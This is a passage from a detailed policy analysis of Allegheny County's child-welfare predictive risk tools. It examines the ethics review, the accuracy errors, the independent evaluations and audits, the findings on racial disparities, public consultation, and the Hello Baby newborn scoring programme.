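The reviewers next consider whether the county may use the data. Families can rarely give meaningful consent, because they often have no real choice about giving information to a court or a welfare office. A call to the hotline gives the county a reason to proceed without consent, because someone has raised a concern about a particular child. The county would have no such reason if it scored every newborn. Scoring only after a call also means opening fewer families' records. And if screeners may already look at those records, the tool is a more effective way of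 doing something the county already permits. The reviewers note that this last point holds only to the extent that a diligent screener could, in principle, have found the same information.

Race is a harder issue for the review. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child-welfare system. Dare and Gambrill compare this with policing. If officers stop young Black men more often because of bias, they will also find more offences among them, and a model trained on those records will lead officers to stop them again. The reviewers think the hotline is different because after a high score, a professional visits the home, finds out how the family is really doing, and offers help with any problem. They conclude that the objections to using biased data for punishment don't apply to the tool.

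The reviewers conclude that using the tool is ethically appropriate if the county follows their recommendations. With more accurate predictions, the county investigates fewer families needlessly and misses fewer children at risk, so they find it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate tool.

The comparison with existing practice works better here than it did in New Zealand, because someone has to decide whether to investigate each hotline report. Screeners' decisions before the tool also left room for improvement. They had investigated 48% of the cases the model rated lowest, and only 1% of those investigations led to a placement within two years. They had screened out about a quarter of the children it rated highest.

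### Whether an investigation helps the family

The argument about race depends on investigations being mainly a form of help. But in the 2017 report on their method from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the tool's developers wrote that investigations can harm families and that, other things being equal, society should want as few as possible. According to the department, about 9% of the investigations that screeners chose to open under the first version of the tool led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

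Dare's most important recommendation in New Zealand was that families should be free to refuse help. In Allegheny, an investigation begins without the family's agreement, and a court can order what follows. Dare and Gambrill ask that any response be supportive and no more intrusive than necessary, but they don't estimate how much harm a needless investigation does.

The contrast with policing is also weaker than they suggest. A police stop is a further inquiry too, and the officer may find nothing. It is unfair partly because the record of the stop counts against the person later. The Allegheny tool counted recent reports about a child, so a neighbour's biased call could raise the family's next score whatever an investigator found.

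The reviewers did have some evidence that a closer look reduces bias. The county then required a "field screen", a check on the child's safety before any decision to investigate, for every report involving a child under seven. The developers found that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children when they had to order this check, and more inclined to screen them in when they did not. That suggests more information can correct a mistaken suspicion. But the evidence supports the field screen, which comes before an investigation, and at the launch the county lowered the age for compulsory field screens to under four. It also added other triggers, such as a fourth report in two years with no investigation, and let staff request a field screen at any time.

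Dare and Gambrill also suggest that racial gaps in the data may not be a concern if they reflect greater need, perhaps because of poverty. But they say in a footnote that the developers seemed to have shown that poverty alone did not explain the gaps.

The review also does not establish that help would work. The reviewers ask, by analogy, what good it does to diagnose more asthma if no effective treatment follows. As evidence that effective help exists, they cite Dare's 2013 review, which had found weaknesses in the studies of all six programmes it considered. They do not assess any of Allegheny's own services.

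### Accuracy about removal and accuracy about maltreatment

Dare and Gambrill refer to the most accurate "risk prediction measure" but do not name the outcome it predicts, and they leave the details to the developers' papers. The hospital records described earlier give some reason to think that the placement score reflects real danger. But until late 2018, the number screeners saw could come from the new-report score, which the county later dropped.

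Chouldechova and colleagues, who included several of the tool's developers, imagine an oracle that knows with certainty which children will enter foster care. Its predictions would still reproduce any bias in officials' decisions to remove children, and they wouldn't show the county which service would keep a child safely at home. So there is an ethical argument against the most accurate instrument after all, because it may be predicting the wrong outcome.

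The county's decision about race followed similar reasoning. Adding race made the placement model slightly more accurate, raising its reported AUC from 76% to 77%, but it would also have raised the share of Black children in the mandatory group from 51% to 56%. Both versions flagged the same proportion of deaths and near-deaths, so the developers recommended leaving race out, and the county agreed. The choice was sensible, although accuracy alone would have favored including race.

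The county has not always kept the distinction clear in public. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A 2024 research summary from the department describes it more exactly, as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal.

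### Accuracy figures the reviewers could not check

The review contains no accuracy figure of its own. The developers published an AUC of 76% for the launch model, but this figure was too high. Chouldechova and colleagues report two mistakes, which the team found only after the launch.

The developers had split the records into training and test data at random rather than by family, so one child's record could be in the training data while a sibling's record from the same call was in the test data. Siblings often enter care together, so the training data indicated some of the outcomes in the test data. The developers had also chosen the placement model's 71 variables using all the records, including the test data.

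The county now puts the launch AUC at 70%. Chouldechova and colleagues give 74% for a copy of the launch model built from the training records alone, and 70% for a regression using every variable. At a threshold that flagged the top quarter of scores, the copy caught 54% of the children who later entered care, compared with the 58% first reported. The mistakes had a larger effect on the proposed successor, a "random forest", which combines many decision trees. Its AUC fell from 88% in the 2017 report to 77% when the team tested it on children and calls absent from the training data.

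Chouldechova and colleagues write that finding the mistakes sooner would not have changed whether or how the county used the tool. That is plausible, because the tool still predicts well above chance on the corrected figures. A more serious gap in the reviewers' case is that decades of research showing statistical models generally predict better than experts support their general claim, but don't show that this model predicted better than these screeners, who heard the allegation, which the model did not use.

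The developers' comparison with a checklist used a Californian tool, Californian families and a shorter follow-up. A later study compared a similar model and a checklist on the same state's data, and its results support the reviewers. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, among the 7% of children the model rated highest, 75% later entered care, compared with 50% of a same-sized group chosen using the checklist.

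An ethicist could not reasonably have found the errors in the AUC from the developers' summary. A statistician might have, because the 2017 report's description of the method shows that the developers chose the variables before they split the data. New Zealand's ministry had sent its second model to outside experts, but the documents Allegheny published include no outside statistical review from before the launch.

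### What the county did with the recommendations

The county answered the review in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

| Dare and Gambrill's recommendation | The county's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write protocols for using data about relatives and others who are not the main concern of the call | Privacy is not a relevant concern, because screeners could already see the data | Declined |
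| Give scores only to trained staff who need them | Only screeners and their supervisors will see them | Adopted, probably because of the review |
| Train staff about errors, stigma and confirmation bias | Staff had three hours of training, which drew on the review | Adopted; the review shaped the content |
| Let experienced staff judge how to respond to a score | The score should never override a worker's judgement | Apparently already planned |
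| Keep the response supportive and unintrusive | The county's aims are protective | Agreed, with no specific change |
| Make sure effective services follow | The county shares the concern, but its immediate aim is to choose the right children to investigate | Deferred |
| Keep monitoring the tool | Two outside evaluations, regular reports and a check of the model within a year | Evaluations already planned |
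| Provide enough resources, and do not use the tool to cut staff | None | Unanswered |

The county dismissed the privacy concern because it owned the data and the same staff would use it for the same purpose. This partly answers the reviewers, but they had asked for protocols even on the assumption that screeners could already see the records. Looking up a lodger's jail record because it seems relevant is different from collecting data on everyone connected with every call. Chouldechova and colleagues estimate that reading the full history of everyone named in a call could take hours, while county staff typically spent 30 to 60 minutes on a report. In practice, even a diligent screener could not have reviewed as many records as the tool.

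The launch version also calculated and stored every variable the developers had tested, including hundreds that didn't affect any score. The county later began removing unused variables to make the tool faster. A protocol on relatives' data might have led the county to consider removing them earlier, for privacy reasons.

The decision to hide scores from investigators is the best candidate for a change the ethics review actually caused. The developers describe considerable debate about it, so it was apparently an open question. Chouldechova and colleagues link the decision to the reviewers' warning about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits an existing belief. They were involved in the project and wrote after the decision, and no dated earlier plan confirms their account. The restriction has lasted, though in 2019 the county considered showing scores to the managers and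 supervisors of investigations.

Chouldechova and colleagues also link the review to a rule that the model could use race only if this made it substantially more accurate. The published review proposes no such rule, so it may have come from discussions around the review. Training had less effect than the reviewers hoped, since researchers who later interviewed screeners found that the screeners knew little about how the tool calculated its scores.

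The county's web page says that formal evaluation began in 2015, but the county invited bids only that December and chose the evaluators in early 2016. It had still planned the evaluations before Dare and Gambrill finished their report, so their recommendation to evaluate the tool endorsed a decision the county had already made.

On services, the county wrote that the "intervention" following a prediction was the investigation itself. This weakens the reviewers' argument about race, which relied on a high score leading to help as well as an investigation. The county still quoted the reviewers' strongest sentence, about the ethical problem of not using the most accurate measure, but left out the words that made their approval conditional.

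### The reviewers' independence

The 2017 report on the method lists Dare and Gambrill, the ethics reviewers, in the group of researchers that bid for the contract in 2014 and won it. In its reply, the county calls them "an independent team of ethicists". In the introduction to its 2019 collection of documents, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services leaves them out of the winning team and presents them separately as the reviewers. The published costs total about $1.19 million, including $500,000 for designing the model, and list no separate payment for an ethics review.

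Dare had also worked with the lead developer before, co-writing the 2012 report that introduced Vaithianathan's New Zealand model. NCCPR, an American advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, objects that a faculty colleague of one of the tool's creators co-wrote the review. Membership of the winning team is a more serious problem, because a reviewer who opposed the tool would have to tell colleagues to abandon the project that had brought them all to the county. Each of the six works in the review's reference list also has Dare, Gambrill or one of the developers among its authors.

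The county's other reviews were more independent. It chose the outside evaluators through a separate competition with seven bidders. For Hello Baby, its later model for families with newborns, it asked Michael Veale of University College London and Deborah Daro of the University of Chicago to write the ethics reviews, according to *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), by the county's Department of Human Services.

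Dare and Gambrill's review still has a good deal in its favour. Gambrill had written about risk assessment and errors in professional judgement for years, and Dare had already worked through the ethics of a similar model. They told the county some unwelcome things, including that better prediction would be hard to justify without trained staff and effective services. Their claim that a model's errors are easier to find than a screener's has held up well. Researchers could rerun the model on old cases and discover that its accuracy figures were wrong, which nobody can do with a screener's judgement. *Better Together?* also gives some support to their hope that better-targeted investigations would help children. Its field experiment found fewer hospital visits associated with maltreatment when staff had a similar tool.

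Dare and Gambrill may also have had influence as team members at a stage when outsiders would have had none. They had already joined when the developers and the county chose, in mid-2015, to do the scoring at the hotline. The developers describe this as the most "ethical" option as well as the most practical. It kept families out of the system unless someone had reported a concern, and much of the reviewers' later argument depends on it. If Dare and Gambrill helped make that choice, it was a larger effect than any in the table, but the published documents do not record who argued for it.

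## Allegheny County and Colorado: what evaluations and audits found in use

Dare and Gambrill expected Allegheny's tool to spare some families needless investigations and to find more children in danger. They could not test this before the tool launched in August 2016. Researchers have since compared the county's decisions before and after the launch, audited the model, and run a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. Decisions improved on most measures, though apparently not because staff simply followed more accurate predictions.

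### Which reports the county investigated

The launch changed which reports led to an investigation but hardly changed how many did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 that screeners were free to investigate or not. The county investigated about 45% of them both before and after the launch, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports with a placement score of 18 or more, and fell among those with low and moderate scores. For reports from before the launch, the researchers used the scores the tool would have given. The share of investigations after which the county provided no services fell from 63% to 56%. The Hillman Foundation paid for the study, and Chouldechova had earlier written about the tool with its developers.

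The county also hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. Foundations, including the Richard King Mellon Foundation and Casey Family Programs, helped pay for the tool and its evaluation, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The first evaluation, published in April 2019, covered 17 months of use and checked whether outcomes departed from their earlier trend. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) notes that this evaluation had limited power to detect effects. The evaluation's results suggested that screeners chose more accurately which reports to investigate, especially reports about white children.

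The second evaluation covered a later version of the model. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. As a check, they used reports of abuse or severe neglect, which the county must investigate whatever the score. If an outcome changed as much for these reports as for the others, the tool was probably not the cause.

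The chance of an investigation rose by about two percentage points, mostly because screeners investigated more of the families with the highest scores. Removals within six months of an investigation fell by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points in the check group. The tool might therefore account for about 1.2 points of the fall, but this estimate is uncertain because the pandemic began during the study and the county changed other policies along with the model. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they cannot fully separate these effects.

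The evaluators had hoped that better screening would send investigators to more families who needed services, but the share of investigations that led to services fell by eight percentage points. A similar fall in the check group suggests that other policies were largely responsible, which makes this measure a poor test of the tool.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used more years of data, covering 93,650 reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They counted a case as missed if screeners closed a report without an investigation and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of discretionary reports about white children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those about Black children. That is about three fewer missed cases per 1,000 reports in each group.

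Investigations with no removal in the following six months also fell, from 37.0% to 35.6% of discretionary reports about white children and from 42.8% to 41.2% of those about Black children. They rose among families with the highest scores, as expected when the software defaults to an investigation, though some of those families may have received useful help.

Two of the paper's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract. They disclose this in the paper, and also that they still work for the county and have interests in a data-consulting company. Foundations including the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation have supported their research on such tools since 2014. The lead author, Katherine Rittenhouse, had separate funding from an ethics institute at the University of California, San Diego. Other researchers can apply to the county for the same data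 to check the results.

These measures still depend on officials' decisions to remove children. If caseworkers remove a child unnecessarily, the study counts an earlier decision not to investigate as a mistake. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often caseworkers remove children wrongly, because caseworkers never see the score. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison over time, but the absolute numbers of missed cases are less reliable.

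### The randomised trial in Colorado

A trial in one of Colorado's largest counties avoided this problem by using hospital records. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe the trial in *Better Together?*. Vaithianathan's research centre had built the county's tool, which predicts removal within two years, and also ran the random assignment. The Princeton Center for Health and Wellbeing paid for the study.

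In this county, teams of about five workers decide together which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a team heard the allegation read aloud, then looked up the family's score. The tool displayed no score for a randomly selected half of families, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group. Staff did not have to consult or follow the score, and no score triggered a default decision.

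The trial followed 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that can signal maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or drug exposure, into one index of harm. Children whose families had a visible score did better on the index by a modest 0.05 standard deviations. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than the other children. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

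The evidence is promising but not conclusive. If the tool had no effect, a difference in the index at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.046). The evidence on injuries was weaker (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combined them. All six kinds became less common, although none of the decreases was statistically significant at the 5% level. Removals and visits with a confirmed diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect.

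Staff investigated about 30% of families with or without scores. Unexpectedly, seeing a high score did not make them more likely to investigate. Yet they seem to have chosen better when they had scores. The children they screened out had fewer hospital visits related to harm afterwards, though this difference was not significant at the 5% level. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without scores.

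According to notes from the meetings, teams that could see a score were slightly more likely to discuss siblings, custody and how the family's situation had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The tool may have helped by saving staff the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving more time to consider the new allegation. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any reminder of that history would have helped as much as the score.

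The trial supports Dare and Gambrill's hope that children would benefit, but gives less support to their main reason for it, the accuracy of the predictions. If a plain summary of a family's records would work as well, an agency could get the same benefit without ranking families by risk.

### How caseworkers use the scores

Recordings from Douglas County, also in Colorado, show that a score can have little effect on a discussion. Wildeman and three co-authors, none of whom had helped to develop the county's tool, studied meetings held soon after it was introduced. The county filmed 52 meetings and got usable recordings of 41, covering 207 reports. Staff could see the score in only some of the meetings.

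The researchers found only two decisions that staff changed because of a high score. When a score disagreed with their own view, caseworkers usually discounted it, saying the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or did not account for its present situation. They did not object to the tool in principle.

A randomised trial in the same county found slightly shorter discussions and some change in how often staff investigated. It could not reliably measure effects on children because the pandemic disrupted it and because, when a family was reported twice, staff could see a score the first time but not the second.

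Allegheny's staff face more pressure to act on a high score, because the default is then to investigate. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed the county's workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They found that this kind of organisational pressure affected how far staff relied on the tool, as did staff's knowledge of a family when it included information the model lacked. Even so, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated only 66% of the discretionary reports marked "mandatory screen-in", so staff overrode the default for about one in three.

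Dare and Gambrill wanted experienced staff to decide how to respond to a score, and in that respect the tool has worked as they hoped. But a score cannot prevent many mistakes if staff disregard it. In Allegheny, the largest changes came among families whose scores triggered the default, so the county's policy may have mattered as much as the model's accuracy.

### When the tool showed wrong scores

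For part of the tool's first years, a fault in the live system made some scores wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero for facts about a family that should have had another value. Most of the affected scores were close to correct, but some were far off. The county found the fault only after launch, then corrected it and let researchers study what had happened.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw with the correct scores, recalculated later from the full records. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the others. Staff were right to be concerned about the underscored reports, since more than half of those investigations led to services, compared with 15% of investigations into the others.

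Staff could do this because they had heard the allegation and could still look up the family's records themselves. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the launch would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

Staff were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, doing so only partly and only at the top of the scale. When the tool wrongly marked a report as a mandatory screen-in, they still investigated 57% of the time. Many of those investigations would have happened anyway, given the county's overall rate of about 45%, but some families probably faced an investigation because of a software fault.

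The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the original scores because the county had since learned more, for example that it had recorded the wrong person as the alleged abuser. In those cases the original score did not result from a software error, and a screener who seemed to correct it may simply have heard the right name on the call.

### Why studies disagree about race

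In April 2022 the Associated Press reported research suggesting that the Allegheny tool could worsen racial disparities. Four years later, Rittenhouse and colleagues concluded that it had reduced them. Both results can be true because the researchers asked different questions.

The press report drew on *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which compared the decisions staff made while using the tool with a simulation in which the tool decided alone. The rate of investigation was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children in the simulation, and 9 points higher in the staff's decisions. The county then sent the researchers an updated dataset, and their *Extended Analysis*, published that month, reached the same main conclusion.

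Staff narrowed the gap partly by discounting old information. In a 2022 blog post with the same title as the paper, GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the child's present situation.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared real decisions before and after the launch. Before the launch, the county's investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar scores and other recorded features, it shrank from 6.4 points to 3.3. The researchers object that the simulation is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair criticism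 of anyone who treats the simulation as a record of what happened, but the simulation is still useful to an agency deciding how much discretion to leave its staff.

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a statistics non-profit, examines how the model's design affects the labels it gives to families. One important choice was to label the whole household according to the highest score in the family. If someone reports concern about a five-year-old with a score of 5, the household is still labelled high risk if a 15-year-old in the same home has a score of 18.

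Under this rule, the model labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. The auditors found that individual children's scores were split similarly between the two groups at most points on the scale, though not at the top or bottom. Black households also scored higher than others with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the difference. The county has a reason to consider every child, since an older sibling may also be in danger. But its developers mostly tested accuracy for individual children, not for the household labels that staff see.

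| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Real decisions before and after launch, 2015 to 2017 | Slightly fewer investigations of Black children, slightly more of white children |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Real decisions before and after launch, 2010 to 2019 | Gap in investigations falls from 10.9 points to 7.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Real decisions with the tool and simulated decisions by the tool alone | Gap of 9 points with staff, 20 without |
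| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Real decisions before any tool and with the later model | Gap in investigations falls by about a third, not statistically significant |
| ACLU | Labels the model gives to households | 33% of Black households high risk, 20% of others |
| *Better Together?* | Families randomly assigned to have a visible score or none, in Colorado | Fewer investigations of Black children, but only 170 in the sample |

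The Allegheny figures are reasonably consistent. The tool alone would have produced a gap of about 20 points, compared with about 11 for screeners without it and 8 or 9 for screeners with it. This comparison is only approximate because the studies cover different years and count cases differently.

The tool could make screeners' decisions more equal, despite having a larger racial gap than they did, mainly because of its effect on the families with the highest scores. Before the launch, screeners investigated high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white families, by about 9 points. After the software began defaulting to an investigation for both, the gap fell to about 3 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results suggest that the tool mostly added investigations of high-scoring white families whom screeners would previously have passed over.

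That is an improvement if the investigations protect children. If they mostly harm families, the tool has spread the harm more equally without reducing it for Black families. The fall in missed cases supports the view that investigations protect children, but only if the removals were justified.

The change may not have lasted for all families. The overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then grew again, while the gap among the highest scores stayed narrow. The effect on removals is less certain. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, but in the researchers' preferred analysis the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

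Rittenhouse and colleagues say they know of no other change to screening that explains the timing. But the county also relaxed its rules on field screens at the launch. Screeners had been more willing to investigate Black children when a field screen was not required, so this change would have tended to widen the gap and probably does not explain why it narrowed.

Allegheny County reported a larger reduction in racial differences than the researchers did. Its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of the second Stanford evaluation, reports that the racial gap in removals disappeared, but does not mark this result as statistically significant. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote that the tool and the accompanying policies generally narrowed racial differences but did not eliminate them, and that some differences in later outcomes widened.

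The same summary cites early figures from the Colorado trial, describes the studies as being in "striking alignment", and marks a 56% fall in racial gaps in hospital visits as statistically significant. Grimon and Mills have since found that their software ran one of the tests incorrectly, and they no longer describe the reductions in hospital disparities as significant. Their result on investigations is also uncertain, because some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. When staff could not see a score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, a difference that largely disappeared when they could see one.

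### Old records, disability and the Justice Department

The ACLU's auditors also questioned which facts about a family the model should use. They obtained the county's training data and the weights for the version in use in 2021, then retrained the model without certain kinds of information to see how much accuracy it lost.

They first removed juvenile probation records. In the training data, 27% of reports about Black households involved someone who had been on juvenile probation, compared with 9% of reports about other households. Without these records, the model's AUC fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%, and the model labelled over 10% fewer of the affected families as high risk.

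Other variables record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or ever been eligible for public benefits. Parents cannot change this history. At least one of the benefits variables applied to 97% of reports about Black households and 80% of reports about other households. Removing all the "ever" variables again lowered the AUC, to 73.7%.

This is a strong argument that the county could do without these variables, but weaker evidence that they cause most of the racial gap. For reports naming at least five people, the model recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the "ever" variables, the gap was still 15.6 points. The remaining variables carry much of the same information.

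The audit's findings on disability concern three variables in the 2021 model about whether a child, parent or alleged abuser had received public behavioural-health services, which cover mental health and addiction. Among pairs of people whose records were otherwise identical, the auditors found that a behavioural-health record for the alleged abuser raised the score by up to three points. Three points would be enough to bring a child with a score of 15 to the threshold for a default investigation.

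Some of the conditions recorded in these data count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division were examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The lawyers had encouraged critics to submit formal complaints.

The Justice Department does not appear to have announced any finding, lawsuit or settlement about the tool, and the county has continued to use it. The lack of an announcement does not mean the department has ruled the tool lawful, since it can close an inquiry without publishing its reasons.

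The audit could not show how often a disability variable led to an investigation, because it studied the model, not staff decisions. It also covered only one version of the model in detail, but the version in use when the audit was published in 2023 still included behavioural-health diagnoses. The auditors asked the county for comments twice before publication and received no response.

### What the ethics review could have found

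Dare and Gambrill foresaw the main concern about race, and expected that a closer look at each family would correct for bias in the data. The later studies suggest that staff did correct the tool, but often before any investigation, using information they already had. Dare and Gambrill did not anticipate that the tool might also correct staff decisions, by prompting staff to investigate white families they would otherwise have passed over.

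The reviewers also warned that staff might misunderstand a score or give it too much weight, but staff in both states often gave it little weight. The reviewers were right to ask for continued monitoring, since nobody had found the fault in the live data before the launch.

Their recommendations did not address disability, permanent records such as "ever in jail", or the use of one child's score to label a whole household. Their request for rules on relatives' data came closest, and the county declined it. All three features were in the design before launch. A reviewer with the training data could have removed groups of variables and compared the results, as the auditors later did. A lawyer could have asked, without seeing any data, why the model used mental-health diagnoses.

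The fault in the live data was different because the historical records did not contain it. The county could still have found it without using the scores on real families, by running a silent trial and comparing each live score with one recalculated from the stored records.

Only real use could show how often screeners would override the default or how scores would change a team's discussion. Even a good simulation could not have predicted that the racial gap would narrow in the first year and then partly return.

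### Changes to the tool since launch

The county has changed the tool several times, but the published documents rarely connect a change to an outside evaluation.

| Change | When | Did an evaluation or audit cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the faulty database queries | After the launch, by 2020 | The county's discovery of the fault did; no outside evaluation is on record as the cause |
| Replaced the first model and stopped predicting new reports | Late 2018 | The developers had planned to rebuild the model from the start |
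| Updated the model again | January 2019 | No; the available data had changed |
| Added a default to screen out reports with scores below 10 if every child was over 11 | November 2018 | No published link |
| Extended that default to scores up to 12 if every child was at least seven | October 2019 | No published link, though it followed the first Stanford evaluation |
| Removed some public-benefits data | Late 2018 | No; the format of the data had changed |
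| Behavioural-health variables | Still in use in 2023 | The ACLU's audit had led to no known change |

The Stanford evaluations came too late to guide the design of the versions they studied. The county published the first in April 2019, about four months after replacing the model that the study evaluated. The second appeared in March 2023 and used data that ended two years earlier. Both could still help the county decide whether to keep using a tool of this kind.

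## Consultation with families, and Allegheny's scoring of newborns

Allegheny County consulted the public about both of its child-welfare models. It held community meetings before it launched the hotline screening tool in 2016. From 2017 it held a longer series of discussions about Hello Baby, a programme that scores the families of newborns and offers help to those with high scores. Families had some influence on how the county approaches parents, but nothing in the public record suggests that they could have stopped it from scoring newborns.

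### What the county asked, and whom

In its history of the hotline tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) lists community meetings among the design steps but does not say who attended, what it asked them or whether it changed anything afterwards. According to the history, the department and the researchers made the main decision after DHS awarded the contract in 2014, when they considered several uses for predictive models and chose child welfare. The meetings may have influenced smaller decisions, but the history contains no evidence that they did.

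The county kept a better record for Hello Baby. Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) lists nine groups that officials met, including families who had used prevention services, frontline staff, paediatricians, family-court judges, funders and civil-rights organisations. Officials asked families and workers how comfortable they were with using data to find and approach parents. But the five themes the county published are all about services, and none concerns the model or its data. For example, people wanted fewer separate services for each family, staff who could build trust, and no promises that the county could not keep.

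The timing of these discussions also limited what families could decide. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby* web page, the idea of a prevention programme supported by a predictive model dates to 2015, two years before the discussions began.

### Objections to the model and objections to the agency

Two research teams asked people with experience of child-welfare agencies about prediction tools. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including parents who had been involved with an agency, agency staff and service providers. The research team included Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who had built Allegheny's hotline tool. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from general distrust of the existing system. The researchers recommended more transparency and better communication.

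In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Stapleton and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether agencies should use these models at all. They ran seven design workshops with 35 people who worked in the system or had been affected by it. Participants worried that the models repeat the system's existing problems or make them worse. They suggested other uses of data that would support families, and remedies that need little or no technology. Neither team drew a random sample, so the studies cannot show how common these views are.

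A parent may object to a model's design, for example because it counts an old court case or because nobody will tell her the score. The county can respond by dropping the variable or disclosing the score. Another parent may object to the agency itself, believing that it investigates families for being poor or removes too many Black children. A more accurate model would not satisfy that parent, because the agency would still send the same investigators to families' homes.

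A consultation about design cannot resolve this disagreement. If officials ask only which data to use, a parent who wants fewer investigations can either suggest removing a variable, and so appear to accept the model, or raise a complaint that the officials have no power to settle. Whether to reduce investigations depends on budgets, the legal definition of neglect and how much the state should intervene in families. The officials could still record the complaint and pass it to the elected leaders who decide these matters.

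### How Hello Baby scores families

Hello Baby partly avoids the objection to investigations, because it offers help instead. The county created it because in about half of cases where a child died or nearly died from abuse or neglect, nobody had reported the family beforehand. A hotline tool could not have helped those children.

The programme began in September 2020 in one part of the county and later expanded to the rest. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020) describe the first model in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*. They trained it on children born between 2012 and 2015 to predict removal before the third birthday, which happened to about 18 in 1,000 children. The model used 59 variables, including birth weight, the mother's age and smoking, the parents' court records and earlier child-welfare reports. Some of those reports dated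 from the parents' childhoods and named them as victims.

| Tier at launch | Share of births | Children removed by age three | Share of all removals | What the family is offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5% | 20% | 54% | A social worker and a family engagement specialist from Healthy Start, a community agency |
| Family Support | 24% | 3% | 43% | Outreach from a neighbourhood family centre |
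| Universal | 70% | Under 0.1% | 3% | A website, a helpline and other general services |

The AUC was 92%, far higher than for the hotline tool. One likely reason is that many newborns' families have no record of serious trouble, which makes them easy to rank below the others. Even so, four out of five children in the Priority tier were not removed. Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), written for the public, gives the correct removal rate of 20% but then describes it as "around 1 in 4".

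The model still selected families better than the simple rules that prevention programmes often use. Children in the Priority tier were 5.5 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. Children of teenage mothers were 3.3 times as likely. The data included only 93 such cases, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the model also did better on more common problems such as maternal homelessness.

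Non-white children made up 27% of births and 56% of the Priority tier. The developers argued that a fair model for a beneficial service should select white and non-white families with similar levels of risk. The results were mixed by that standard. About 40% of white families and 38% of non-white families in the tier experienced at least one of several serious problems, but 25% of the white children were later removed, compared with 16% of the non-white children. Non-white families therefore qualified for Hello Baby at a somewhat lower risk of removal, which favors them if the program is a benefit. If it brings unwelcome attention, they received more of it than their removal rate would justify.

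### The reviewers' answer on scoring without a call

In 2017 Dare and Gambrill treated a call to the hotline as the county's reason for using a family's data without consent. Hello Baby scores every newborn's family unless the parents opt out, even if no one has called the hotline. The programme's two ethics reviewers were Michael Veale, a technology-policy scholar, and Deborah Daro, a child-maltreatment prevention expert at Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

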